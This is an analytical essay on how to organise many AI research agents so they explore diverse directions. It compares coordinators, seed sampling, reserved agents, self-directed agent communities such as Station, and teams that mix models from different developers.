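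Wen and colleagues have a different objection, which is that evolutionary search, which selects and alters ideas according to their scores, ignores why an idea scored badly. An agent could rescue the collapsed training run, for example, by reading the logs. They accept that evolutionary search can maintain diversity aggressively by giving extra weight to neglected directions with low scores. But they would rather improve agents that learn from their own experiments because these agents, unlike a fixed search rule, get better whenever the underlying models do.

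That is a good reason not to let scores alone decide whether an idea is kept, although it comes from their preliminary development work. It is a weaker reason to do without an archive, because a laboratory can have an agent read the logs of a failed attempt before the program decides whether to keep the idea. Agents that diagnose failures well can still stop pursuing a direction when another scores higher, as the jailbreak teams did when one family of methods scored higher than the others.

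Unlike the grid, IDEAgent's own archive makes its judges' priors harder to correct. It turns rejected ideas into general patterns and instructs the model to avoid them. This saves effort when the judges are right, but if they underrate a good direction, their mistake goes into every later prompt as a warning.

### Letting agents act on different guesses

A coordinator that is unsure which direction is best can let its agents act on different guesses. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) presents a method of this kind, called seed sampling, for many agents that explore the same unknown environment at once. Each agent gets a random seed, which picks out one possible version of the environment from the agents' shared beliefs, and acts as if that version were true. New data from any agent updates these beliefs, but each agent keeps its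 seed, so it doesn't change its plan at every step.

In the 12-agent example, one draw would be a guess about which directions are live. An agent might draw B and D as live and A and C as empty. Suppose each agent works on a randomly chosen live direction from its draw, and draws again if there are none. On average, 6.4 agents then work on A, 3.8 on B, 1.7 on C and 0.2 on D. The expected number of results is 1.05, a little less than the 1.13 from the coordinator's division but much more than the 0.60 from sending everyone to A.

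Seed sampling removes most of the wasteful duplication without anyone working out where the next agent would add most. This is useful when the coordinator can't list the returns in advance and has to learn them as agents explore.

Seed sampling is bad at reaching underrated directions, however. The one-at-a-time rule reaches D with its 15th agent. In seed sampling, each agent acts on its own draw and ignores how many others are already on A, so about 76 agents would have to draw, on average, before one chose D. If the coordinator rated D at 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the one-at-a-time rule would reach it with the 34th agent, and seed sampling would need about 7,600. These figures describe only the first round of assignments, because results from A, B and C would shift the coordinator's beliefs in the meantime. If those beliefs leave D out entirely, no draw will include it.

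### Choosing directions as a set

A coordinator can also generate several candidates for each agent and pick the combination that overlaps least. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* does this for human researchers. After some pairs of people in its pilot received nearly the same suggestion, the project built DivAlign and tried it on 95 AI researchers in five subfields.

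For each researcher, a model reads a biography and up to 15 recent papers, and writes a profile of the person's past work, the tools and datasets they have built, and the problems they have left open. It uses the profile to propose several directions. It then scores each one on whether the researcher could carry it out, whether they know enough to defend it, and whether it would stretch them. The average of the three is the fit. Finally, the system chooses one direction per person, starting with whichever pairing of researcher and direction has the highest value of

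fit − λ × (greatest similarity to any direction already chosen)

where λ sets how heavily overlap counts. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and a researcher has two candidates. One has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to a direction that somebody else has already received, so its value is 0.71. The other has a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.4, so its value is 0.72, and the researcher gets that one. The rule uses the greatest similarity because one near-copy is a problem even if all the other directions are far away.

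The average similarity of each direction to its nearest neighbour was 0.704 when each researcher got a single suggestion based on a rough profile. It fell to 0.663 with detailed profiles and each researcher's best-fitting candidate, and to 0.608 with the penalty for overlap. The directions chosen under the penalty kept 99.9% of the fit, so most researchers evidently had a second candidate about as suitable as their first, at least according to the model's scores.

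A laboratory could use the same rule with expected results in place of fit. Real directions overlap, although the 12-agent example treats A, B, C and D as separate. If one agent reweights the training data and another filters it, they may well make the same discovery, and a coordinator that adds up their prospects will count it twice. The rule would correct this error. The penalty may also help a slightly underrated direction, which the coordinator could now choose because it differs from the others.

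The method can only choose from the candidate lists, though, and much of the variety in DivAlign's lists comes from the researchers, who have different histories. In the pilot, a direction written for one researcher suited the others noticeably less well. Copies of a model don't have different histories, so a laboratory would have to invent some, perhaps with personas, or let the agents build up records of different projects.

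### Reserving agents for directions the coordinator doubts

If a listed direction is rated too low, a laboratory can overrule the coordinator and set aside a few agents for it. In the 12-agent example, where D gets no agents, the two that add least are the fifth on A, which adds 0.019 expected results, and the last on either B or C, which adds 0.025. Moving both to D therefore loses 0.044 expected results if D turns out to be empty.

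If D is live, at least one of the two agents will find its result three times out of four. So the move gains 0.75 × *p*, where *p* is D's true probability, and it pays if

0.75 × *p* > 0.044

which means if *p* is above about 6%. At the coordinator's own estimate of 2%, the laboratory loses about 0.03 results on the move. If D is really as good as B, at 40%, the expected total rises from 1.13 to 1.39. The best possible plan for that case would give 1.41, so two agents recover nearly all of what the wrong rating cost.

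A laboratory that knew D was at 40% would not need a reserve, so the value of a reserve depends on how often low ratings are badly wrong. Suppose that some directions rated at 2% are really at 40% and the rest are rated correctly. Reserving two agents is then worthwhile if more than about one in ten of the low-rated directions is really at 40%. With a single reserved agent, the laboratory gives up less, only the fifth agent on A, so the threshold falls to about one in twenty.

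The laboratory can learn that proportion from the reserve. If it reserved two agents for a low-rated direction in each of a hundred similar problems, it would lose about four results out of 113. The reserved agents would find one or two results if the ratings were right, but about thirty if every one of those directions was as good as B. The coordinator can't distinguish between these cases using its ordinary records.

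For this to work, the laboratory should pick the reserved directions at random from the low-rated ones. If the coordinator picks them, it will choose the ones it doubts least, and the results will provide little evidence about the others. The same data would help with Chen and colleagues' proposal to train a model to predict which interventions will work, so that long experiments go to the most promising ideas. A model trained only on directions the coordinator had favoured would have no evidence about the others.

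The calculation depends on the example's assumptions, particularly that agents find results quickly. If each agent on a live direction had a 10% chance of finding a result instead of 50%, two agents on D would miss a real result about four times out of five, and the laboratory would learn much more slowly. A direction that needs a critical mass of agents would need a larger reserve. Reserved agents must also stay where the laboratory puts them, since an agent with the same prior as the coordinator has the same reasons to give up on D.

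### Taking directions from outside the model

A reserve can only draw on the directions the model has listed, so any other direction has to come from people, existing papers (as IdeaTaste's topics did), an unexpected experimental result or a different model.

The best test of human directions, the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, found little benefit from them. Twenty-eight researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, wrote 30 training methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had already published on the fault they chose and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The 30 runs that started from these ideas reached similar scores to 30 runs on the same faults and models that started without one. The earlier comparison of 21 teams also showed that giving each agent in a team a different human idea didn't help on jailbreaks.

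If the coordinator's priors had held agents back on these tasks, better starting directions should have produced better results. They didn't, which is evidence against the reply, at least where a program can score the work. An agent could train and test a method in about half an hour of training time plus evaluation, and a run typically tried about 150 methods. After that many corrections, the starting point hardly matters. The agents also made progress quickly on their own, and across the main runs on all ten faults, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run.

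But the experiment was a weak test of directions from outside the model, because the human ideas were not far from the model's own. On sycophancy and power seeking, the judges rated the human ideas 36 and 41 for surprise, slightly below the agents' own winning methods. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. People who know a literature will often start from similar ideas to models trained on it. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't show whether human ideas help in general, because agents in both sets of runs read the same survey of earlier work and only the choice of starting direction differed.

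The reply holds up better in open-ended research, where nothing returns a score every hour, so an agent makes fewer attempts and gets less help in leaving a bad one. When the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* committed to an unpromising approach, they had no leaderboard to show them that they should stop. Agents are also more likely to drop a good direction that comes from outside. Chen and colleagues let agents abandon the human idea if another mechanism clearly did better on a benchmark. Without a benchmark, an agent has to rely on the same judgement that led it to leave the direction out in the first place. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

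People may contribute more by supplying questions than methods. Tang and Yang found that agents usually changed the method and kept the question, so a model's list is most likely to lack new questions. In the product study, Terwiesch and colleagues gave the model problems that students had identified and asked for different solutions, and the ideas were clearly more varied than those the model produced alone. However, random personas produced slightly more variety without human help, so this is not yet evidence that the model needed people to reach those ideas.

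A stronger test would ask a model a thousand times for directions on an open-ended problem, then collect researchers' directions that the model never suggested. Some agents would have to work on the researchers' directions for a fixed period without switching, while others worked on the directions the model suggested most often. Experts would judge the finished research without knowing where each direction came from.

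## Central direction compared with agents that choose for themselves

Reserves, archives and outside ideas leave a coordinator in charge and are meant to compensate for its mistakes. A laboratory could also do without a coordinator and let its agents choose their own directions. It would lose the planned division of labour, but an agent could still pursue a direction it liked that the coordinator would have rejected. The value of this second chance depends on how much the agents' judgments differ.

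### Second chances for a rejected direction

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares economic systems by how they decide which projects to approve. Anyone who judges projects sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones, and the way an organisation combines its members' judgements affects which of these mistakes it makes more often. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects on their own, so an inventor whom one company turns away can try another.

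Suppose that a judge accepts a good research direction with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and that different judges make their mistakes independently. The share of directions that pass then depends on the rule:

| Who has to approve | Good directions that pass | Bad directions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 60% | 30% |
| Either of two judges (polyarchy) | 84% | 51% |
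| Both of two judges (hierarchy) | 36% | 9% |
| At least two of three judges | 65% | 22% |

If one judge's approval is enough, a good direction is turned down only when both judges reject it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. About half of the bad directions also pass under this rule. With ten independent judges instead of two, 97% of the bad directions would pass, so the judges would filter out almost nothing.

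Which rule is better depends on the resources a failed attempt uses. If ten of a hundred directions are good, the polyarchy approves about eight good directions and 46 bad ones, and the hierarchy approves about four good and eight bad. The polyarchy needs 43 more attempts to get nearly five more good directions, so it is better if a good direction is worth more than about nine times the resources used to try one. Research agents need few resources for each attempt, which favours the polyarchy, but only if there are enough agents to try the extra directions. A laboratory with only ten agents, each assigned at random to an approved direction, would get three good directions under the hierarchy and one or two under the polyarchy.

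The last row of the table is a committee, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compare with the other two forms in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. With these numbers, a committee of three is better than a single judge at both accepting good directions and rejecting bad ones. But it needs three evaluations for every direction, and much of their analysis compares the gains from extra evaluations with the cost.

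If the judges are identical copies that always reach the same verdict, a second opinion adds nothing, and every row of the table becomes 60% and 30%. A laboratory that replaced its coordinator with a thousand copies of the same model, each deciding for itself, would approve the same directions as before and lose the coordinator's ability to spread the agents across different directions.

Real copies sometimes disagree, but this may not help much. Suppose a model accepts six in ten good directions 97% of the time and the other four only 5% of the time, so that it accepts about 60% overall. If a direction can also pass by winning a second copy's approval, the total rises only to about 64%, because the second copy mostly approves what the first one approved. An independent judge with the same 60% acceptance rate would raise it to 84%. Directions that the model's prior counts against are still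 unlikely to pass with a second copy.

A single decision-maker also makes an organisation's performance less steady. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time in a more centralised system, where a very capable decision-maker improves many appointments. A poor one presumably worsens as many. A coordinator with bad priors could misdirect every agent until the laboratory replaced it, though copies of it that chose separately would have the same bad priors.

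The case for letting copies choose therefore depends on whether something other than their weights makes them judge differently. They might have different instructions, read different papers or learn from different experiments. But agents that work together influence one another, which can make them more alike.

### What conversation does to agents' ideas

To measure this influence, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had small groups of agents write research proposals. In the main comparison, three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, discussed a topic for four rounds and then wrote one proposal together. Each kind of group held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 machine learning topics, such as robotics and causal reasoning, and so produced 1,000 proposals.

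The main measure was the Vendi score, an estimate of how many effectively different proposals a set contains. To calculate it, one puts the similarities between all pairs of proposals in a matrix, divides by the number of proposals, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to one:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the proposals are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are zero. If half the proposals are copies of one idea and half are copies of a completely unrelated one, two eigenvalues are one half and the score is 2. When five doctoral students in AI judged which of two sets was more varied, the score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

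| Group | Vendi score, all topics pooled | Overall quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior peers (first-year doctoral students) | 8.08 | 7.88 |
| A leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 |
| A mix of senior and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different disciplines | 4.65 | 8.50 |

The junior peers' proposals were much more varied than the interdisciplinary experts' and scored only 0.6 points lower on quality. They also scored highest on feasibility, at 7.95 against 6.42 for the experts. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the proposals and judged their quality, so these scores may partly reflect the model's own biases.

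Chen, Tong and colleagues think that the experts deferred to one another and settled on safe generalities. A simpler explanation is that the experts' prompts always described an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic. "Clinical" and "biological" were among the ten most common words in the titles of their proposals. In neuroscience, their titles repeatedly combined computational models, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, while the junior groups wrote about hippocampal memory, attention and alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. Expertise alone did not narrow the ideas, since senior researchers' proposals varied slightly more than junior researchers' in a separate test where three agents talked as equals. A coordinator that gave every team the same three specialists could narrow the teams' work in the same way.

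The paper also describes a collapse of variety under a discussion leader, although groups with a leader have the second-highest score in the table. That score pools all 20 topics, so it partly reflects differences between the chosen topics. Variety within each topic matters more for crowding. The 50 proposals on a topic had an average Vendi score of 2.29 with a leader and 3.09 when three senior researchers talked without one. The gap also appeared at two other settings for text randomness. A comparison elsewhere in the paper implies a score of 1.66 for groups without a leader, which would reverse the result, but the runs at the other settings make 3.09 more believable.

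The transcripts suggest how a leader narrows a discussion. In one session on neuroscience, the leader asked one collaborator to cover applications of brain imaging and the other to cover limitations and ethics. The second collaborator opened with "Building on Collaborator 1's point", and the group proposed using brain imaging to treat disorders of memory and decision-making. Openings that signal agreement appeared in about 61% of the sessions with a leader, and phrases that signal disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. The collaborators added about as much new material per turn as the junior peers did, but it stayed much closer to how the discussion began.

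### Why a discussion leader is not a coordinator

The leader in this experiment divides a topic among agents within one conversation, and everything they say goes into one proposal. A coordinator, by contrast, gives agents separate projects, each with its own result. The experiment measured variety across 50 conversations, but nobody divided the topic among them, and each leader began without knowing what the other 49 had chosen.

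The study therefore tests how a leader influences its own group, not how well a leader can assign different directions to different groups. If one leader had seen all 50 discussions on reinforcement learning, it could have sent one group to work on exploration and another on safety. In the experiment, 50 copies of the same leader each chose separately how to open the discussion, and the collaborators mostly followed. This is closer to a laboratory with no coordinator, where every team has its own manager and all the managers are copies of one model. The low variety is a reason to have somebody assign directions across teams.

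The results on group size also concern a single conversation. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the average Vendi score within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide this score by the number of agents and report that the yield per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Most of that fall was inevitable, because each group wrote one proposal regardless of size, which kept the total at 50 per topic. Still, more than twice as many agents produced only 7% more variety. Two separate groups of three would have written two proposals, and some of the extra proposals might have been different.

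The paper recommends protecting agents' independence, but the evidence for one method is mixed. In the nominal group technique, which people use to avoid groupthink, everyone writes down ideas alone before the discussion. With GPT-5.1, this raised the average variety score within a topic from 1.66 for an ordinary discussion to 2.53, but letting every agent see the whole conversation produced a higher score of 2.82. With DeepSeek-V3 playing senior researchers, writing alone first also produced less variety than full visibility, 2.67 against 3.13. Writing ideas privately may not help much if the group then has to merge them into a single proposal.

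### Six agents that chose their own directions

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests agents that choose separate projects and keep separate results. Its system, Station, simulates a research community in which six agents run experiments, publish papers in a shared archive and send one another messages. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each has its own research style, such as analytical or creative. A new agent spends its first 20 turns without access to the community's papers or messages, so it can form a view before others influence it.

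For the test, Du and Chung took the main research question from each of three recent conference papers. The first was whether an AI agent that solves box-pushing puzzles forms internal plans. The second was whether a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure that allows its outputs in one context to be predicted from its outputs in others. The third was how recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store information about the past. The agents got the question and the experimental set-up but not the paper's findings. They had no access to the web and no score to guide them. After 300 turns, another agent combined their work into a report, and a model counted how many of the paper's ten to twelve main findings the report stated and supported with evidence.

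Two more centralised systems worked on the same questions. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a root agent assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. AI Scientist-v2 runs experiments as a branching search under one controller, and Du and Chung tried it separately with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
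| Internal plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure of outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, and the differences are far larger than the variation between runs. The grading also seems reliable. In the paper on internal plans, one author checked six reports without knowing which system had written them, and 64 of the 66 judgements matched the model's.

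According to the records of the planning task, the centralised systems chose unsuitable things to look for inside the puzzle-solving agent early on, and this held back their later analysis. This may be one way in which central control hurt, since a single controller's early mistake can affect the whole run. Six agents that choose separately get several chances to start well, which is the advantage of a polyarchy.

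They also pursue more bad directions, as a polyarchy would. The same author rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. This sample leaves out the proposals that led towards the published findings, so it makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was. But a lot of their effort still went into work that an expert considered unimportant.

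Agents that chose for themselves still had preferences in common. On the question about recurrent networks, they often tried to increase how much the networks remembered, which they could measure, and neglected to explain how the networks forget. They recovered only 7.4% of the findings on how nonlinear networks discard old information. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys where the light is best. It appeared even among agents from three developers.

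Station also ran once on each of two questions with no paper to rediscover. One was how a model can pick up another model's preference, such as a liking for cats, by training on number sequences that the other model wrote. The agents found that the preference transferred best when the set of add-on weights used in training was intermediate in size. Human researchers had found the same thing around that time, but a follow-up showed that the pattern disappears when each size has a suitable learning rate and there is enough data. The agreement between agents and people was therefore weak confirmation. The agents also found that training only the model's early layers restored transfer where it had failed, which appears to be a new result. The effect held when Du and Chung repeated the experiment with other animals.

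### Enforcing a choice without making it

Station has a central authority, the Supervisor, but it doesn't choose directions and is instructed not to suggest topics. An agent takes on this role after publishing a paper and can then no longer run experiments or publish. Each of the other agents has to send the Supervisor a proposal and commit to the chosen direction for at least 60 turns, a fifth of the run. The Supervisor checks on them regularly and rejects almost every request to switch early, unless the work has become impossible.

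The argument for a single coordinator combines two powers, choosing directions and keeping agents on them. The Supervisor has only the second. The objection about learned priors applies only to the first, because a coordinator doesn't need good taste to stop an agent from giving up after one failed experiment. A laboratory could therefore let agents, people or a random draw choose the directions, and use a coordinator only to keep agents on them. The jailbreak teams whose different starting ideas soon converged had nobody to keep them on those ideas.

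However, a Supervisor of this kind can't prevent duplication, because it isn't allowed to redirect agents that propose the same direction. The results measure how much of each paper the agents recovered, not how often they did the same work.

The agents weren't left entirely to their own judgement. Every 50 turns, each one had to review its work as an outside expert would, and GPT-5.5 wrote the review whatever model the agent normally used. Some review prompts asked for new ideas, which the agent was then supposed to try. One model's prior could therefore influence all six agents, even though each had chosen its own direction.

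When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and the reviews, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The average project length fell from 67.0 turns to 55.5, and the largest losses were in findings that required agents to build on earlier results. In the full system, 71.7% of the reviews led to experiments that deepened or checked the existing direction. The test removed both features at once, so it can't show how much the Supervisor contributed. Even without either feature, Station recovered three times as many findings as the best centralised system on that question, so most of its lead came from something else.

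### What else differed

The agents' freedom to choose may not explain Station's results. Du and Chung decline to credit decentralisation for them, because the systems also differed in several other ways.

One difference was that Station combined three model families, whereas each run of AI Scientist-v2 used only one. AI Scientist-v2 didn't do well with any of the three, averaging 14.4% with GPT-5.5, 17.2% with Claude and 20.6% with Gemini, so Station's lead can't be due just to having a better model. Combining the models may have helped, but this wasn't tested, because no version of Station ran on a single model.

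The working environment was different too. Station's agents had private notes, a library of reviewed papers and a coding assistant that ran their experiments. Successor agents could take over unfinished work. A centralised system with the same facilities might have pursued a line of research for longer.

The systems also had unequal token budgets, which limit how much text the models can generate, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. On the planning question, Station produced 7.5 to 9.0 million tokens and Codex 3.3 to 4.3 million. But Station had already recovered 72.4% of the findings after a hundred turns, when it had used only 3.2 to 3.5 million. On recurrent networks, AI Scientist-v2 used several times as many tokens as Station and recovered far less. Du and Chung gave the centralised systems at least as much total time for running experiments as Station used on average, and some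 runs took much more.

Du and Chung instructed Codex's root agent to maintain diverse approaches and to move converging agents towards neglected ones, as a central coordinator is supposed to do. Codex still recovered only 15.4%. However, they adapted the instructions from a prompt for proving a mathematical conjecture, and the instructions strongly emphasize checking and narrowing claims. A system that followed them might spend its time testing one result instead of looking for the next.

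The choice of questions may also have favoured Station. It did best on the question about internal plans, and Chung co-wrote the paper on that subject, although he and Du fixed the list of findings before any of Station's runs. Some of the models may also have seen that paper in training, since it came out in April 2025 and their training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026. A finding counted only if the report gave experimental evidence for it, so memory alone can't explain the results, but remembering the paper could have suggested where to look.

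Anthropic's April comparison of directed and undirected agents isolates the effect of assigning directions much better, but its task had an automatic score. Station could provide the missing test on open-ended questions. Its Supervisor already reads every agent's proposal, so it could assign the directions in half of the runs, with the models, tools and 60-turn commitment unchanged. A third set of runs could assign directions at random from the agents' own proposals, which would separate the effect of the Supervisor's judgement from the effect of keeping the agents on different directions.

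## Populations that mix different models

Station ran its agents on three model families, but nobody tested how much that helped. Unlike copies of one model, different models may propose directions that the others would never list, and they may fail for different reasons when they work on the same direction.

A second model adds more directions the more its preferences differ from the first model's. In the example with twenty directions, ten copies of one model that choose independently cover between four and five. If five of the ten agents instead run on a second model that is just as narrow but prefers five other directions, the ten cover about six on average. If the two models share a top choice and differ only in their next four, the agents cover about five. A coordinator that gave each agent a different direction would cover ten, so mixing models is a weak remedy for duplication. Mixing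 may do more to reduce omission, because one model might propose a direction once in fifty attempts that another proposes once in a million.

The benefit of different failures is easiest to see with a direction that really does hold a result. Suppose each attempt has an even chance of finding it. Three independent attempts then have a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of at least one success. If all three always share one outcome, they are no better than a single attempt, at 50%. Copies of one model probably fall in between. If they share an outcome 60% of the time and are independent otherwise, the chance is

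0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.65

Adding more copies of the same model helps little. Six copies reach 69%, and no number of copies can exceed 70%. Three copies each of two models would reach 88% if the two models fail independently.

### How different today's models are

The study by Tang and Yang has the most direct figures for research, because five models proposed ideas in the same research areas. The table shows the average embedding distance between two ideas, grouped by where they came from.

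| Source of the two ideas | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Both from GPT-5.4 | 0.518 |
| Both from Llama-3.1-8B | 0.545 |
| Both from Hermes-4-14B | 0.553 |
| Both from Gemma-4-31B | 0.562 |
| Both from Qwen3-35B | 0.572 |
| Two different models | 0.570 |
| Human papers | 0.599 |

Mixing models closes only a small part of the gap with people. Ideas from the same model are 0.558 apart on average across the four open-weight models, and ideas from different models are 0.570 apart. In an equal mix of the four, a quarter of all pairs would still come from the same model, so the average distance would be about 0.567, a little over a fifth of the way from 0.558 to the human figure. This estimate is rough because the 0.570 includes pairs with GPT-5.4, whose ideas were the most alike and came from a small sample. A laboratory that already used Qwen would gain nothing on this measure. Ideas from different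 agent frameworks were 0.572 apart, so changing the software around a model may spread ideas about as much as changing the model.

Average distance doesn't show whether one model proposes research directions that another misses, but Tang and Yang's keyword comparison gives a hint. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the open-weight models, covered 36.3% of the next year's most common keywords, while Gemma, almost four times its size, covered 25.9%. But Llama's ideas had a lower citation score, 0.383 against 0.441. Adding a weaker model may therefore widen a laboratory's coverage while lowering the average quality of its ideas.

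*Artificial Hivemind* reported average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same everyday, open-ended request. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival developers in China and the United States, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. The paper warns that combining models may not bring true diversity if they share training priors. However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that answers to one prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Only the upper end of the range between models therefore suggests that they converge on ideas, since the lower end is about what one would expect without convergence.

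The same critique also examined the content of answers from 15 recent models asked for metaphors about time. Of these answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. No other comparison appeared in more than 18.4%, but there were dozens of rarer ones, including a glacier and a calligrapher. This looks like the case in which models share a most common answer and might differ in their less common ones. It is uncertain whether they do differ, because much of the variety came from five models that offered several metaphors at once.

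Another of its calculations suggests that different models' answers remain somewhat distinct. *Artificial Hivemind* pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike, which came from about eight models. The 50 would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do so may only be repeating a common human metaphor. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, made the comparison with people that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. They gave 102 people and 22 models three standard creativity tests, one of which asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork. For the statistical tests they kept one model from each of seven developers, so that similarity between models from the same developer could not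 explain the result. Individually, the models did as well as people or better, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did. A prompt that encouraged creativity reduced the difference only slightly. However, the tests ask for words and short phrases, which is a very different task from planning an experiment.

Different models probably produce similar ideas because they are built and trained in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgements with people's, lists training text from the same large web collections, similar architectures, the same next-word prediction task, and overlapping fine-tuning methods. Varying the prompts doesn't fully remove the similarity. In *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from several providers still leaned heavily towards digital and technological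 solutions.

Still, a mixture of models can give varied answers even when each model alone does not. *DAK-UCB* (2026) prompted Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Gemma 3 for a sentence about a vibrant city in North America. Each model's answers had little variety but differed from the other models' answers, so a mixture was substantially more varied than any one model. A coordinator would therefore want models that differ from one another more than models that are each highly varied.

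Models that propose different ideas may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Unlike the 60% in the earlier calculation, this figure counts only the questions that both models got wrong. Larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A laboratory that mixes the few best models may therefore be choosing the ones whose errors overlap most.

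### What mixed teams have achieved

In their study of research discussions, Chen, Tong and colleagues also tried groups in which one agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, one on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4. In the larger of two experiments, the agents played first-year doctoral students and wrote 50 proposals on each of 20 topics. The average Vendi score within a topic was 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 2.87 for GPT-5.1 alone in the same roles. The mixed groups' proposals were more varied than those from DeepSeek-V3 alone on 19 of the 20 topics.

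The smaller experiment, with 25 discussions on each of five topics, gave a different picture:

| Group | DeepSeek-V3 only | Three models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from different disciplines | 2.20 | 2.94 | +34% |
| A leader with two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 | +15% |
| Junior peers | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that mixing models restores variety in groups where authority suppresses it, but adds none among junior peers because their discussions are already as varied as they can be. Their larger experiment contradicts the claim about junior peers. The comparison in the table was also uneven, because the DeepSeek-V3 groups wrote 50 proposals per topic and the mixed groups wrote 25. A smaller set of proposals tends to have a lower Vendi score, so the table probably understates how much variety mixing adds.

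Another reason to doubt the 34% gain is that it may have come from the agents' roles rather than the mix of models. The appendix describes the agents in the mixed expert groups as senior researchers, and three DeepSeek-V3 agents that played senior researchers and talked as equals scored 3.09 with no other models in the group.

A single model can match even the 3.40 that the mixture scored in the larger experiment. DeepSeek-V3's senior researchers scored 3.45 when Chen, Tong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is, from 0.7 to 1.0. The study also included no groups that ran only on GPT-4o or only on Claude, and either model alone might have scored as well as the mixture.

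All these groups merged their members' contributions into one proposal. It would be more useful to know what happens when each model writes its own proposals. The Vendi score would make the result easy to interpret. Suppose three models write equal numbers of proposals and each model's set has a Vendi score of 2.8. The combined set would still score 2.8 if the three sets were indistinguishable, and 8.4 if they had nothing in common.

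Medicine provides more useful evidence on failures than brainstorming does, because a diagnosis is right or wrong. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) compared teams of models from different companies with the best single model and the best single-company team. The mixed team's advantage was greatest when its models differed most in which cases they solved. A team of Gemini copies did worse than Gemini alone on both sets of cases. The paper attributes this to shared biases, which reinforced one another until the team discarded correct diagnoses that the single model had reached.

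A mixture can also do worse if some of its models are weak. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer the same question and another model combines their answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the different models with repeated answers from one strong model. After correction for length, this version won 65.7% of comparisons with seven model calls, while a three-layer mixture of different models won 65.4% with 13. According to the paper, the quality of the combined answer depends heavily on the quality of the answers that go into it, and mixing models often lowers the average quality of those answers.

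This result is about merging answers, and a research laboratory doesn't have to merge its projects. A poor answer can make the combined answer worse, whereas a poor project wastes an agent without harming the other projects. The laboratory can keep the best result and ignore the rest, provided it can tell which one is best.

### When diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004) argue in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* that diversity can matter more than ability. In their model, each solver starts from a given solution and improves it until it can find nothing better. Team members take turns, so one can continue from where another got stuck.

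Suppose a training method can be at one of four levels, with 4 the best. Model X can take it from level 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, but cannot improve on 3. Model Y can take it from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, but cannot improve on 2. If all four starting levels are equally likely, X finishes at 3.5 on average and Y at 3.0. A second copy of X adds nothing, since it gets stuck at level 3 too. X and Y together always reach level 4, even though Y is weaker on its own.

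Hong and Page proved that a team of solvers drawn at random can outperform a team of the best individuals from a large pool. The theorem depends on some strong conditions:

- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, at least one type of solver in the pool can improve it.
- All the solvers agree on which of two solutions is better.

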